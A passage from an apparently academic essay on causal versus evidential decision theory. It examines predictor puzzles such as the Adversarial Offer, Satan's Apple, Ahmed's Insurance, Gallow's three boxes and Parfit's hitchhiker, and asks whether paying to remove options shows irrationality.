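The buyer needn't be wrong about any fact. He knows how accurately the seller predicts his choices. Once he has paid, he agrees with her that his box has only a 25% chance of containing money, which makes it worth 75 cents, and he could have foreseen that he would. CDT doesn't treat this as a reason not to buy, because buying doesn't affect which boxes contain money.

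A defender of CDT can point out that people who walk away also give up an expected gain of at least $1.25. The seller has probably foreseen that they would decline, so each box has at least a 75% chance of containing $3. EDT agents get better opportunities here, just as two-boxers say that one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. That explains why a CDT agent can't expect to make $1.25, but not why he should lose 25 cents on average when he could have walked away.

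### Paying on Monday

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a way to avoid the offer. The seller made her forecast on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that if he pays her $0.20, she won't present them. She hasn't tried to forecast whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

If he pays 20 cents on Monday, he removes both boxes and keeps only the option of buying nothing, so he is certain to be 20 cents poorer. If he refuses both offers, he loses nothing, whatever the seller forecast. Refusing to pay on Monday therefore leaves him a way to guarantee $0, so by Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, he should refuse to pay.

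A buyer who follows CDT pays the 20 cents. On Monday he can't yet choose what to do on Tuesday, so he forecasts it. He expects to buy one of the boxes, though he may not know which, and he thinks there is a 75% chance that the seller has left that box empty. Tuesday's offer is therefore worth −$0.25 to him, so he would rather lose 20 cents. If the seller is right with probability r, he should pay at most 3r − 2 dollars, which is 70 cents if she is right 90% of the time. He should pay nothing if she is right two-thirds of the time or less.

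The first version of the offer cost him money only on average. This one produces a *sure loss*, meaning that his choices lose money whatever happens, although other choices would have avoided the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the sale, rather than letting the buyer undo the purchase for a small fee once he regrets it, because a CDT buyer who foresaw that he would undo the purchase might not buy in the first place. They also answer the complaint that the seller profits only because she knows more than the buyer. A third person could make the forecast, fill the boxes and hand them to her closed, so that she would know no more about their contents than he does.

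Oesterheld and Conitzer blame Tuesday's purchase, although Monday's payment looks like the foolish step. Given that the buyer is going to buy a box on Tuesday, paying on Monday is rational under any of the theories. Someone who followed EDT on Monday and knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too. Only the buyer on Tuesday thinks a box is worth more than its price. The seller hopes he will refuse to pay on Monday, because she expects to make 25 cents from the sale on Tuesday and his payment would give her only 20.

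It is hard to justify his change of view overnight. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who wants to be bound before the forecast and free after it can explain that she no longer has any influence over the money once the forecast is made. EDT agents change their minds in a similar way when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Before they look, they would pay to be bound to one box, but once they see what is in the boxes, their choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and they take both. Here, though, the seller made her forecast on Sunday and the buyer has learned nothing since, so the only change between Monday and Tuesday is that he can now buy a box.

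Some philosophers doubt that a sure loss proves anyone irrational, but they would still have to respond to the first version of the offer, where a single choice under CDT loses money on average.

### How good the seller has to be

The most complete defence would be to show that nobody could predict a CDT buyer well enough to run this scheme. With $3 in the boxes the seller has to be right more than two-thirds of the time, but she can change the sum. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can use any amount between $2 and

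$2 / (1 − 2ε).

Any amount above $2 makes at least one box look worth buying under CDT, and the seller profits on average if the amount is below a limit set by her accuracy. That limit is $4 at 75% accuracy and about $2.04 at 51%. At 51%, she could put in $2.02 and make about a cent per sale on average. Random guessing would be right half the time, so any accuracy above 50% is enough.

Most people are at least this predictable, even when it makes them lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. People who tried to follow CDT and varied their choices no better than those players did would lose money to a similar program that sold boxes.

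One could reply that these buyers aren't really following CDT, because a true follower would outguess the seller or choose too erratically for her to predict. But if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can run it in advance and see which box it buys. If following CDT requires being unpredictable, no such program could follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that conclusion unsatisfactory, and it would be odd for a theory of rational choice to imply it.

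Neal developed a more interesting version of the defence for a related two-stage problem. Suppose the agent chooses by pressing a button that switches a display between two options. A timer will stop at a moment he can't judge, and whatever the display then shows is his choice. If each option looks worse as soon as he leans towards it, an agent who reasons by CDT will keep pressing the button. His choice then depends on exactly when he presses, which depends on things like whether he is thinking about dinner or fidgeting in his chair. Neal concludes that reasoning by CDT in such a problem amounts to choosing at random, so a problem that forbids random choice also forbids CDT.

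Neal leaves open whether this carries over to the Adversarial Offer. It would protect the buyer only if his timing were completely unpredictable, since a seller who predicts it slightly better than chance can adjust the prize and still profit. Complete unpredictability seems unlikely for people who lose to a program at rock-paper-scissors. The computer program's timing is predictable, because the seller can rerun its deliberation, including the button presses.

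A defender might instead say that CDT was never meant for predictable agents, so testing it on them is unfair. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they can't say much against this. But they point out that Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages, also contains a predictor. They would still want a theory for agents whose behaviour others can predict, such as artificial agents running a known program.

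### Tossing a coin

The buyer can avoid an expected loss by letting a coin that the seller can't predict choose the box. She always puts $3 in at least one box, so he has at least an even chance of finding $3 and makes a profit of at least 50 cents on average.

But under CDT, he never has a reason to prefer the coin. The value of tossing it is the average of the two boxes' values, which can't be higher than the value of the better box. He may toss the coin if the boxes seem equally good, but CDT also allows him to settle ties alphabetically, and the seller can predict that. She might also break the tie herself by always putting an extra cent in box 1.

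Some CDT agents toss a coin whenever they are indifferent, so the seller needs a different scheme for them. She could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, but this may not work, because a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty will rightly walk away. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore imagine a seller who watches the buyer and empties the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. The toss now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so a CDT buyer values it at about −$1 and won't toss. He is left with the three options he had before, so he buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

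The seller interferes after the forecast only with buyers who toss a coin, and a follower of CDT who knows her rule never does, so her interference is not as unfair as it may seem. If he can choose at random in his head, she would have to detect that too, perhaps from his brain activity. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think this is less realistic than predicting his choice.

### Options he would not regret

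Some defenders of CDT also require a choice to be *ratifiable*, which means that it still has the best expected effects once the agent is sure he will make it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

In the Adversarial Offer, every option fails the test. If the buyer is sure he will take box 1, he should think box 2 has at least a 75% chance of containing $3, so he would rather take box 2. Likewise, if he is sure he will take box 2, he would rather take box 1. If he is sure he will walk away, each box looks worth more than its price, so he would rather buy one. The test therefore rules out walking away as well as the purchases that lose him money.

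If the buyer can toss an unpredictable coin, his one ratifiable option is to give each box an even chance. This works against the original seller, but not against one who leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, because a buyer who was sure he would toss would then prefer not to buy. A defender could demand that the seller also be unable to predict whether the buyer will toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a defender who demands this might as well deny that Newcomb's problem is possible.

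### Staying undecided

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz suggests that if no option is stable, the buyer should not settle on one. He notes that Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a version of CDT that judges options by the credences the agent had before he began to deliberate. Schwarz prefers a version that requires an option to have the highest expected utility at the time the agent chooses it. On this version, the buyer can't rationally decide to buy box 1, to buy box 2 or to buy neither. He should remain undecided between the boxes, as in the step-by-step deliberation about the Frustrater, until something other than a decision settles which one he takes.

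If the seller can't predict how the CDT agent's indecision will end, the agent is in the same position as someone with an unpredictable coin. He makes at least 50 cents on average, while an EDT agent makes nothing. On Monday he expects this profit, so he refuses to pay the 20 cents. CDT therefore doesn't conflict with the options principle in this case.

This reply works if the seller can predict decisions but not how indecision ends. The original problem, however, stipulates that she has a 75% chance of being right about what the buyer does, and an undecided buyer still ends up with a box. If her accuracy extends to undecided buyers, she can predict at least to some extent how their indecision will end.

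Schwarz considers this case too, and says it has "no equilibrium". A buyer who is evenly divided between the boxes expects to lose 25 cents by remaining undecided, but thinks he would gain at least 50 cents by taking either box, so indecision isn't stable. Leaning towards one box isn't stable either, because the other then looks better.

Schwarz suggests two possible responses. The first is that walking away is intuitively better than buying, even though neither is stable. A buyer who expects to follow this intuition on Tuesday has no reason to pay on Monday. The second is that no norm of rationality applies on Tuesday, so the buyer is neither permitted nor forbidden to do anything. In that case, if he expects for some reason to buy a box, he should pay the 20 cents. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be, since CDT would not have permitted the purchase the buyer is paying to avoid.

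On the second view, no choice on Tuesday is rational, so the buyer can't expect to choose rationally. He is rather like Spencer's man with the lesion in this respect. The Guaranteed Principle covers only agents who expect to choose rationally, so CDT would no longer conflict with it in this problem. But CDT would also recommend nothing to someone who can avoid losing money just by walking away, and it is hard to believe that no choice is rational for him.

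### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" raises the same question about indecision. The man must again choose between Aleppo and Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city where it predicted he would go. This time a merchant offers, for a small fee, to decide where he goes by tossing a coin, and Death can't predict how it will land.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu sets out Ahmed's calculation. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the fee be d. If the man has credence a that Death is in Aleppo, then CDT values staying in Damascus at 10a and going to Aleppo at 10(1 − a). These values add up to 10, so at least one option is worth 5 or more. The coin gives him an even chance of survival whatever Death predicted, so paying for the toss is worth 5 − d. CDT therefore never recommends paying, however small the fee. Yet if Death is almost never wrong, the man will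 almost certainly die without the coin, and paying would give him an even chance of survival. Ahmed takes this to show that CDT is false.

Adding the coin to the man's menu is worth nothing to him while he is choosing. But the day before, he would value having only the coin at 5 − d and having all three options at about 0, because he expects to leave the coin alone and meet Death. He would therefore pay almost 5 to have the other two options removed, even though Death has already written down the appointment. The Guaranteed Principle doesn't apply, since the coin guarantees him nothing, but he violates the more general options principle.

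Lu defends CDT by asking how Death could predict a man's choices so well and yet fail to predict a coin. He argues that the story is incoherent, or at least incomplete, until someone explains this, and that any explanation would cast doubt on the intuition in favour of the coin. Solomon, who showed that caution can favour the envelope in the Frustrater, finds that caution makes no difference here, because the coin is as risky as going straight to either city. He suggests that even a cautious man could be indifferent. If Death is in the city he would have gone to, the coin halves his chance of dying, and if Death is in the other city, it raises that chance from zero to a half. But the man can treat these two possibilities as equally likely only if he sets aside his evidence that Death is probably wherever he would go, and a critic of CDT will say that he should not set it aside.

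If the man remains undecided between the cities, something will eventually send him to one of them. In his blog post *Dicing with death*, which borrows Ahmed's title, Schwarz asks whether Death can predict which one. The table gives the average results for agents who follow each theory, assuming for now that CDT tells the man to remain undecided.

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
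| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin, but not how indecision ends | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, and only the third counts against it. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in that row. If the man knows that Death foresees how his indecision will end, remaining undecided means certain death, and every option looks better than that. But no option is stable either. Once he is sure he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival without the fee.

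Schwarz raises the fee to make this seem less strange. Suppose the man will lose his arms if he tosses the coin. EDT still recommends tossing it if life without arms is worth enough to him. But if he is confident that he will toss the coin, he has reason to think that he could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of living and keep his arms. So perhaps tossing the coin isn't clearly rational, and we are drawn to it only because we assume that one of the three options must be rational.

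Schwarz also suggests that, when nothing is stable, the agent can choose by ranking his possible states of mind by how well he should expect to do in each. Being resolved to toss the coin then comes first. If we apply this ranking to the Adversarial Offer, being resolved to walk away comes first, at $0, ahead of buying a box or remaining undecided, at −$0.25. A buyer who knows he will follow the ranking on Tuesday has no reason to pay on Monday.

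This gives a defender of CDT the right answers, but it values the options as EDT does. The defender would follow CDT where it gives a stable answer, as in Newcomb's problem, and something very like EDT where it doesn't. The position has some precedent, since Spencer and Wells also take both boxes and hold that an agent should follow CDT only when it can guide her. But a defender who adopts it must give up the claim that an agent should always choose the option with the best expected effects.

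### Choosing a whole policy

The buyer faces a sure loss because on Monday he disagrees with the choice he will make on Tuesday. Another repair would be for him to do on Tuesday whatever he would have committed to on Monday, had he been able to. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. On Monday he has four policies: pay the 20 cents, or refuse and then buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Refusing both offers leaves him 20 cents better off than paying, whatever the seller forecast, so under policy-CDT he never pays.

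He still loses money on average. The seller has already made her forecast by Monday, so a policy of buying one of the boxes looks better to him than a policy of buying neither. He refuses to pay, then buys a box on Tuesday and loses an average of 25 cents, which is more than the 20 cents he saved by refusing. In the original Adversarial Offer, which has only one decision, policy-CDT recommends the same choice as CDT.

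Policy-CDT's recommendation also depends on which decision we count as the first. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she must follow the policy she would have bound herself to before her first decision, she takes one box, because on Thursday she could still have influenced the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision is on Saturday, and she should take both boxes. A defender of CDT is unlikely to accept that a choice about a peppermint two days earlier can change how many boxes she should take.

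The peppermint makes the same difference to our buyer. If he had to decide about a peppermint on Saturday, before the seller's forecast, he would have wanted at that point to bind himself to buying nothing. So under policy-CDT he should refuse both offers. Without the peppermint, he should buy a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a further difficulty by letting the buyer's wife answer the seller on Monday. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs and decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep her husband away from the boxes. It isn't clear whether his policy on Tuesday should take account of what she would have wanted him to do. If it should, policy-CDT has turned from a theory about one person's plans into a theory about how far people must respect each other's plans. If it shouldn't, the couple lose 20 cents for certain and policy-CDT doesn't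 prevent it.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory would make the peppermint irrelevant if we fixed the agent's "start" once for her whole life rather than at the first decision of each story. But she would then usually take one box in Newcomb's problem, which most people who want to repair CDT are trying to avoid.

### Cautious buyers

Solomon's kind of caution need not stop the buyer from paying to avoid the offer, though it might seem more promising here than in Dicing with Death because he has a safe option. Suppose he weights chances by r(p) = p², as before. A box with chance p of containing money is then worth 3p² − 1 dollars, so he wants to buy it only if p is above about 0.58. Suppose also that the seller's mistakes fall equally on the two options the buyer didn't choose. If the buyer is sure he will buy a box and is evenly divided between the two, each has a chance of about 0.56 of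 containing money, and he would rather walk away. But leaning towards walking away makes him more confident that each box contains money. He ends up indifferent among all three options, with a credence of about 0.95 that he will buy a box, which is high enough that on Monday he would still gladly pay the 20 cents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a different kind of caution, essentially the rule Borchert considered for the Frustrater. An agent without exact credences has several sets of credences and judges each option by the set on which it does worst. Suppose that, for each box, one of the buyer's sets gives it only a 25% chance of containing money. Buying either box then scores −$0.25 and walking away scores $0, so he walks away on Tuesday. If he knows on Monday that he will, he keeps his 20 cents.

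Some philosophers would object that he is refusing two complementary bets. Whenever one box is empty, the other is full, and they hold that a rational person should always be willing to take one side of such a pair. Anyone who maximises expected utility with a single set of credences will do so, which is how the seller profits. Seamus Bradley has argued that an agent with imprecise credences need not accept either side, and that this can protect the agent from other kinds of sure loss.

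The rule has the same weakness here as in the Frustrater case. Once the buyer knows he will walk away, he has evidence that each box is worth more than twice its price, and he has to ignore that evidence to keep his dollar.

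## Sequences of choices in which each step can be defended and the whole loses

One could defend the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday by treating his earlier and later selves as two players who each choose well but do badly together. To judge this defence, we need to know why the two choices together lead to a bad result, which is easiest to see in a case with no predictor.

### Satan's Apple

In a puzzle introduced by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. He offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many slices she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first slice is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, while leaving the Garden is worth −10.

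Eve has a reason to take each slice whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, one more won't make her leave the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra apple. So she takes every slice and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 by refusing them all, and about 0.999 by taking only the first ten.

Suppose that, before Eve starts choosing, someone offers to throw away every slice after the tenth. Eve would then take ten slices and stay in the Garden, so she should pay up to 0.999 + 9 = 9.999 for the offer. She would even pay up to 9 to have the whole apple thrown away. She wants fewer options although there is no predictor, her tastes are stable and she has nothing like Spencer's lesion. Meacham notes that EDT leads her to the same disaster if she thinks her decision about one slice is no evidence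 about her decisions on the rest.

But she would not pay to lose any single slice. If someone threw away only the seventh, she would still take infinitely many others and would be 1/128 worse off. The options principle therefore holds for each of Eve's menus individually, and she would pay only to change infinitely many of them together. She doesn't violate the Guaranteed Principle either, because no single choice guarantees her anything, since she still has infinitely many offers to come after refusing a slice.

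If Eve could choose a whole list of slices at once, she should not choose them all. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that no list would be best, since she could always add a slice to a finite one, but any finite list is better than taking every slice. When the slices come one at a time, she can't choose a list. She can resolve to take a million and stop, but at the next slice she will have the same reason to continue as before. Only binding herself to stop would help, and the binding would have to be very firm, because if she still had a one in ten million chance of taking each later slice, independently of the others, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

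Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't influence her later choices, rationality requires her to take every slice. They attribute her loss to her inability to bind herself, which they don't consider a failure of rationality. To support this, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one slice and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take slice 37. The others should reason the same way, and together they get her thrown out. Arntzenius and colleagues also reject any additional rule that condemns the sequence as a whole, because people face only one decision at a time and such a rule would never give them a reason to act.

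An adviser who thinks the others reason as he does could treat his own refusal as evidence that they will refuse too. Under EDT, this is a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who follow CDT, don't count it as one. Meacham, who rejects the excuse about binding, observes that CDT doesn't recommend itself in Eve's case, because before the first slice, a rule of taking a hundred slices and stopping has better expected effects than following CDT. His own cohesive theory permits Eve to stop at some large number but doesn't require it.

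The puzzle is a problem for anyone who thinks a sure loss always reveals irrationality. *Money-pump* arguments try to show that a preference is irrational because someone could exploit it to drain the agent's money. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* notes that agents like Eve can be exploited this way even though their preferences have no obvious defect, and concludes that if binding and similar remedies fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. A critic of CDT could reply that infinite cases are peculiar and that CDT gets into trouble with only two choices.

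### Ahmed's Insurance

Spencer adapts such a case from Arif Ahmed. A transparent box contains $10. A closed box contains $50 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and a demand that she pay $50 if it forecast that she would take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must make one of two bets. If she bets that the forecast was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

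| | Closed box holds $50 | Closed box holds a $50 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only, bets "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Closed box only, bets "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bets "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the closed box holds the bill. Whatever she does first, she will later bet that the forecast was right, because that bet gains her $15 on average and betting that it was wrong loses her $15 on average. Since she can foresee this, taking only the closed box is worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25 under CDT, and taking both is worth −$15. She therefore takes both, bets that the forecast was right, and loses $15 for certain. Taking only the closed box and betting that the forecast was wrong would have gained her $25 for certain.

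In Ahmed's original version, the agent is certain to get $25 when she could have been certain of $75. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, sets out his argument from this case. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that an agent shouldn't choose an act if she knows that some other particular act would leave her richer. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this rule for acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Since CDT breaks the rule for sequences, its defenders lose their best reason for accepting the rule for acts.

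The post replies that, under the rule for acts, an agent should make the most of what she controls, which is only her present choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither betrayed than if both did. Each can know this and still be unable to bring about the better result alone.

Spencer shows that the two stages of Ahmed's Insurance form this kind of dilemma. In each cell below, the first number is the value of the pair of choices to the agent when she chooses boxes, and the second is its value to her when she bets.

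| | Bets "right" | Bets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, whichever bet follows, and the later self does better by betting on the predictor, whichever boxes she has taken. They end up in the bottom left cell, though both would prefer the top right one. Spencer thinks both choices are rational and concludes that a sure loss doesn't prove irrationality. Ahmed concludes instead that CDT is wrong because it leads to guaranteed losses.

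The two selves both want as much money as possible in total, but they disagree because their credences differ. While the agent is choosing boxes, her credence that the closed box holds the bill is 0.5. Once she has taken both boxes, it is 0.9, although she has learned only that she took both.

### Paying to lose the later bet

Suppose that as she takes her boxes, the agent can pay to cancel the bet on a correct forecast, so that she will have to bet the other way. Taking both boxes would then be worth $35 to her instead of −$15. She should therefore pay up to $50 to have an option removed. This maximum depends on her credences but is always at least $40.

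This is a bad purchase. People who take both boxes and then bet against the predictor lose $45 on average, in addition to what they paid. The agent will regret the purchase as soon as she has taken the boxes, when she would pay up to $30 to have the cancelled bet back.

It is also a problem for Spencer's premise that a rational agent never strictly prefers fewer options. If both choices in Ahmed's Insurance are rational, it is hard to see why this agent would be irrational, since she values her options in the same way. Yet she strictly prefers fewer options. No other difference between the two later menus explains her preference, because she takes both boxes in either case and so will have the same credences when she bets.

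Spencer could answer that he doesn't need such a broad premise. To derive the Guaranteed Principle, he only has to assume that adding options to a menu with a *known* payoff doesn't make it worse, and a bet against the predictor has no known payoff. But a simpler case meets this condition. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has forecast which of two buttons an agent will press. The buttons do nothing. After pressing one, she may bet that the forecast was right, winning $25 if it was and losing $75 if it wasn't, or decline and get $0.

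Once she has pressed a button, the bet is worth 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = $15 to her, so she will take it. But while she is choosing, her credence that the predictor forecast any given button is 0.5, so under CDT, pressing a button and later betting is worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 75 = −$25. If she could pay to cancel the bet as part of the same act, she would pay up to $25, even though she could decline the bet for nothing. This violates the Guaranteed Principle itself. Before she starts choosing and after she has pressed a button, she would pay up to $15 to keep the bet.

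If Spencer said that the agent with the buttons is irrational, he would have to say the same of the first choice in Ahmed's Insurance, because the reasoning is the same. Ahmed's Insurance would then count against CDT directly, as Ahmed thinks, and Spencer would not need the Guaranteed Principle to argue against CDT.

Alternatively, Spencer could restrict the principle to agents whose credences about what is already settled are the same when they compare the menus and when they later choose. This excludes Ahmed's Insurance and the buttons. It still covers the buyer who pays on Monday, and it covers Two Rooms, because entering the room gives the agent no evidence about which box has the money. I think this is the better response, but the restricted principle is less obvious than the one Spencer started from, and it needs more support than the remark that an agent can ignore options she doesn't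 want.

### Gallow's three boxes

Gallow describes a sequence in which CDT agents lose more. A predictor has filled three boxes based on its forecast of which one the agent would end up with. The predictor has an 80% chance of being right and a 10% chance of having forecast each of the other two boxes.

| Forecast | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ends up with A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
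| She ends up with B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| She ends up with C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

She tells an assistant which box she wants. The assistant then offers to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A) for $60, and her choice is then final.

Suppose she names A. She can now end up only with A or B, and B is worth $70 more to her than A under CDT, however likely she thinks she is to switch. If she is sure she will switch, for example, the predictor probably forecast B, so A is worth −$70 and B is worth $0. She therefore pays the $60, and she would do the same after naming B or C. On average she gains nothing from the boxes, so she loses $60. Whichever box she ends up with, she could have had it for free by naming it first and refusing to switch. In another version, she pays $60 just to have the same boxes offered in a different order.

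Gallow doesn't think CDT agents can blame this loss on poor opportunities, since someone who never paid to switch would do better with the same boxes. He compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more cow but together they ruin the pasture. The herders need not be irrational, and neither need the agent's earlier and later selves, who can't coordinate. He adds that EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents in some other sequences. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions behind these charges, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent over time in a similar way.

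Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons can't arise among people who care only about the total good. Herders ruin a shared pasture because each cares about his own herd, but both of the agent's selves care only about her total winnings.

This is right for any finite number of people who share the same aims and the same credences. If each person's act improves the total whatever the others do, then adding the acts one at a time improves it at every step, so they can't end in ruin. The argument doesn't apply to Eve's advisers, because there are infinitely many of them, or to the selves in Ahmed's Insurance, because their credences differ. Gallow's agent is like those selves. While she is naming a box, she may think that all three are equally likely to hold the $100, so paying to switch seems a waste of $60. After naming one, she thinks the switch is worth $70. Still, the pasture is not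 a very good comparison, because naming a box does no damage and the whole loss comes from the switch.

Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor expects the agent to name A and switch to B, it puts the bill in A and nothing in B. If it expects her to name A and keep it, it puts nothing in A and $100 in B. The box a CDT agent names first therefore usually contains the bill, and paying $60 to avoid a $100 bill is sensible. An agent who never switches usually faces boxes with different contents.

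If the predictor is perfect, she would pay up to $60 before the forecast to have the switch removed, because removing it would save her that much. After the forecast, if the predictor has predicted that she will switch, a surprise removal would leave her with the $100 bill, so she would pay up to $40 to keep the switch. As with the buttons, she sees the switch differently only while making her first choice.

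Schwarz also argues that the first choice has no stable solution, not even indecision, and so that CDT neither permits nor forbids naming any of the boxes. If so, a defender could blame the loss on a step that CDT never approved. But his calculation assumes that an agent whose first choice the predictor foresaw ends up with −$160, and this doesn't fit the story. If the predictor foresaw that she would name A and switch to B, then B is empty and she loses only the $60 fee. These are the payoffs for an agent who will switch:

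| | Forecast: names A | Forecast: names B | Forecast: names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She names A | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |
| She names B | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| She names C | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |

If she is evenly undecided and the predictor foresees which box she will name, she expects to lose $60. With even credences about the forecast, each box is also worth (−60 − 160 + 40) / 3 = −$60, so no box looks better than staying undecided, and indecision is stable after all. CDT then permits her to name whichever box her indecision leads to, and afterwards requires her to pay for the switch. With a perfect predictor, she is certain to lose $60 without taking any step that CDT forbids. Discussing the buyer who pays on Monday, Schwarz himself says it would be somewhat problematic if CDT permitted choices that together guarantee a loss.

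### Whether rationality covers a life or only a moment

The philosopher Brian Hedden would not count this against CDT. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) borrows from Derek Parfit the example of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. At 20 he can sign away $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to give to the side he then supports, whatever he does at the other age. So he makes both donations, which cancel out, although at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

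Hedden argues that "ought" doesn't apply to the nobleman's two donations as a pair. This answers the argument that the nobleman's preferences must be irrational because he ought to make each donation, given what he wants at the time, and ought not to make both, so he can't avoid doing something wrong. An option has to be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and her options must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. Hedden argues that only the decisions she can make now meet these conditions. On this view, a sure loss over time doesn't by itself show that the agent is irrational. Some preferences that lead to a sure loss are irrational, such as preferring apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple, but this has to be shown in some other way.

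In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden extends this view to beliefs. What someone ought to believe at a time doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times, and her views about her own past or future beliefs play the same role as her views about other people's. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller and builds two exact copies of her. We can work out what each copy should believe from its evidence without first deciding whether either is the traveller. Hedden also argues that being rational means being sensible given one's perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind.

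If Hedden is right, the sure losses in this section show nothing by themselves. This weakens the thought behind the Guaranteed Principle, because nobody can make another person ignore an option. It doesn't refute the principle, which concerns what an agent prefers at a single moment, such as when she stands at the door in Two Rooms. Her choice there is still hard to excuse this way, since the agent at the door and the agent in the room needn't disagree about where the money is.

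Abelard Podgorski objects in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016) that Hedden's argument resembles Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any instant the arrow occupies one place and isn't moving, and Zeno wrongly concluded that it never moves. Similarly, even if what a person should believe at each instant depends only on her state at that instant, there may be requirements on how she behaves over a period. For example, a person can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over a period. Podgorski suggests that these requirements apply to processes such as reasoning. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one such requirement, to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A follower of Hedden could reply that such requirements matter only because meeting them tends to give people better beliefs and intentions at particular moments.

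The buyer changes his mind overnight without learning anything relevant. A requirement on processes might explain what is wrong with this, even if his judgment on each day is defensible. The agent in Ahmed's Insurance has a reason to change her mind, because by the time she bets she has learned which boxes she took.

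## Parfit's hitchhiker and the rivals of causal decision theory

If paying to lose an option counts against CDT, it also counts against any rival theory that recommends it. An EDT agent takes the envelope in Two Rooms and turns down the Adversarial Offer, which makes EDT look promising as a replacement. But in the well-known case of Parfit's hitchhiker, EDT agents do as badly as CDT agents, and both would pay a great deal to have an option removed.

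### A driver who can tell when people are lying

A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she promises to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying. The traveller cares only about her own interests, and her life is worth $1,000,000 to her. The story comes from Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses it with these numbers against both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT).

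Once she is in town, she should keep the money according to CDT, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. She should also keep it according to EDT, because refusing to pay is no evidence that she is still in the desert when she already knows she is safe. As Arbital explains, an EDT agent who sees herself refuse will conclude that the driver misread her face.

In the desert she can foresee all this, so she can't honestly promise to pay. The driver will believe her only by mistake, which makes her position worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Suppose she could bind herself to pay, and that the driver recognises honest promises as reliably as lies. Her position would then be worth

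0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010.

Under either theory, she should pay up to $979,010 to lose the option of refusing. Even if the driver were only 60% accurate, losing the option would be worth $199,400 to her.

The traveller is in much the same position as the ferry owner, since the driver stops *because* she has bound herself. Once in the car, she would pay up to $1,000 to get the option back. So the story refutes neither theory, but anyone who thinks that paying to be bound in itself counts against a theory has to count it against both.

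### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

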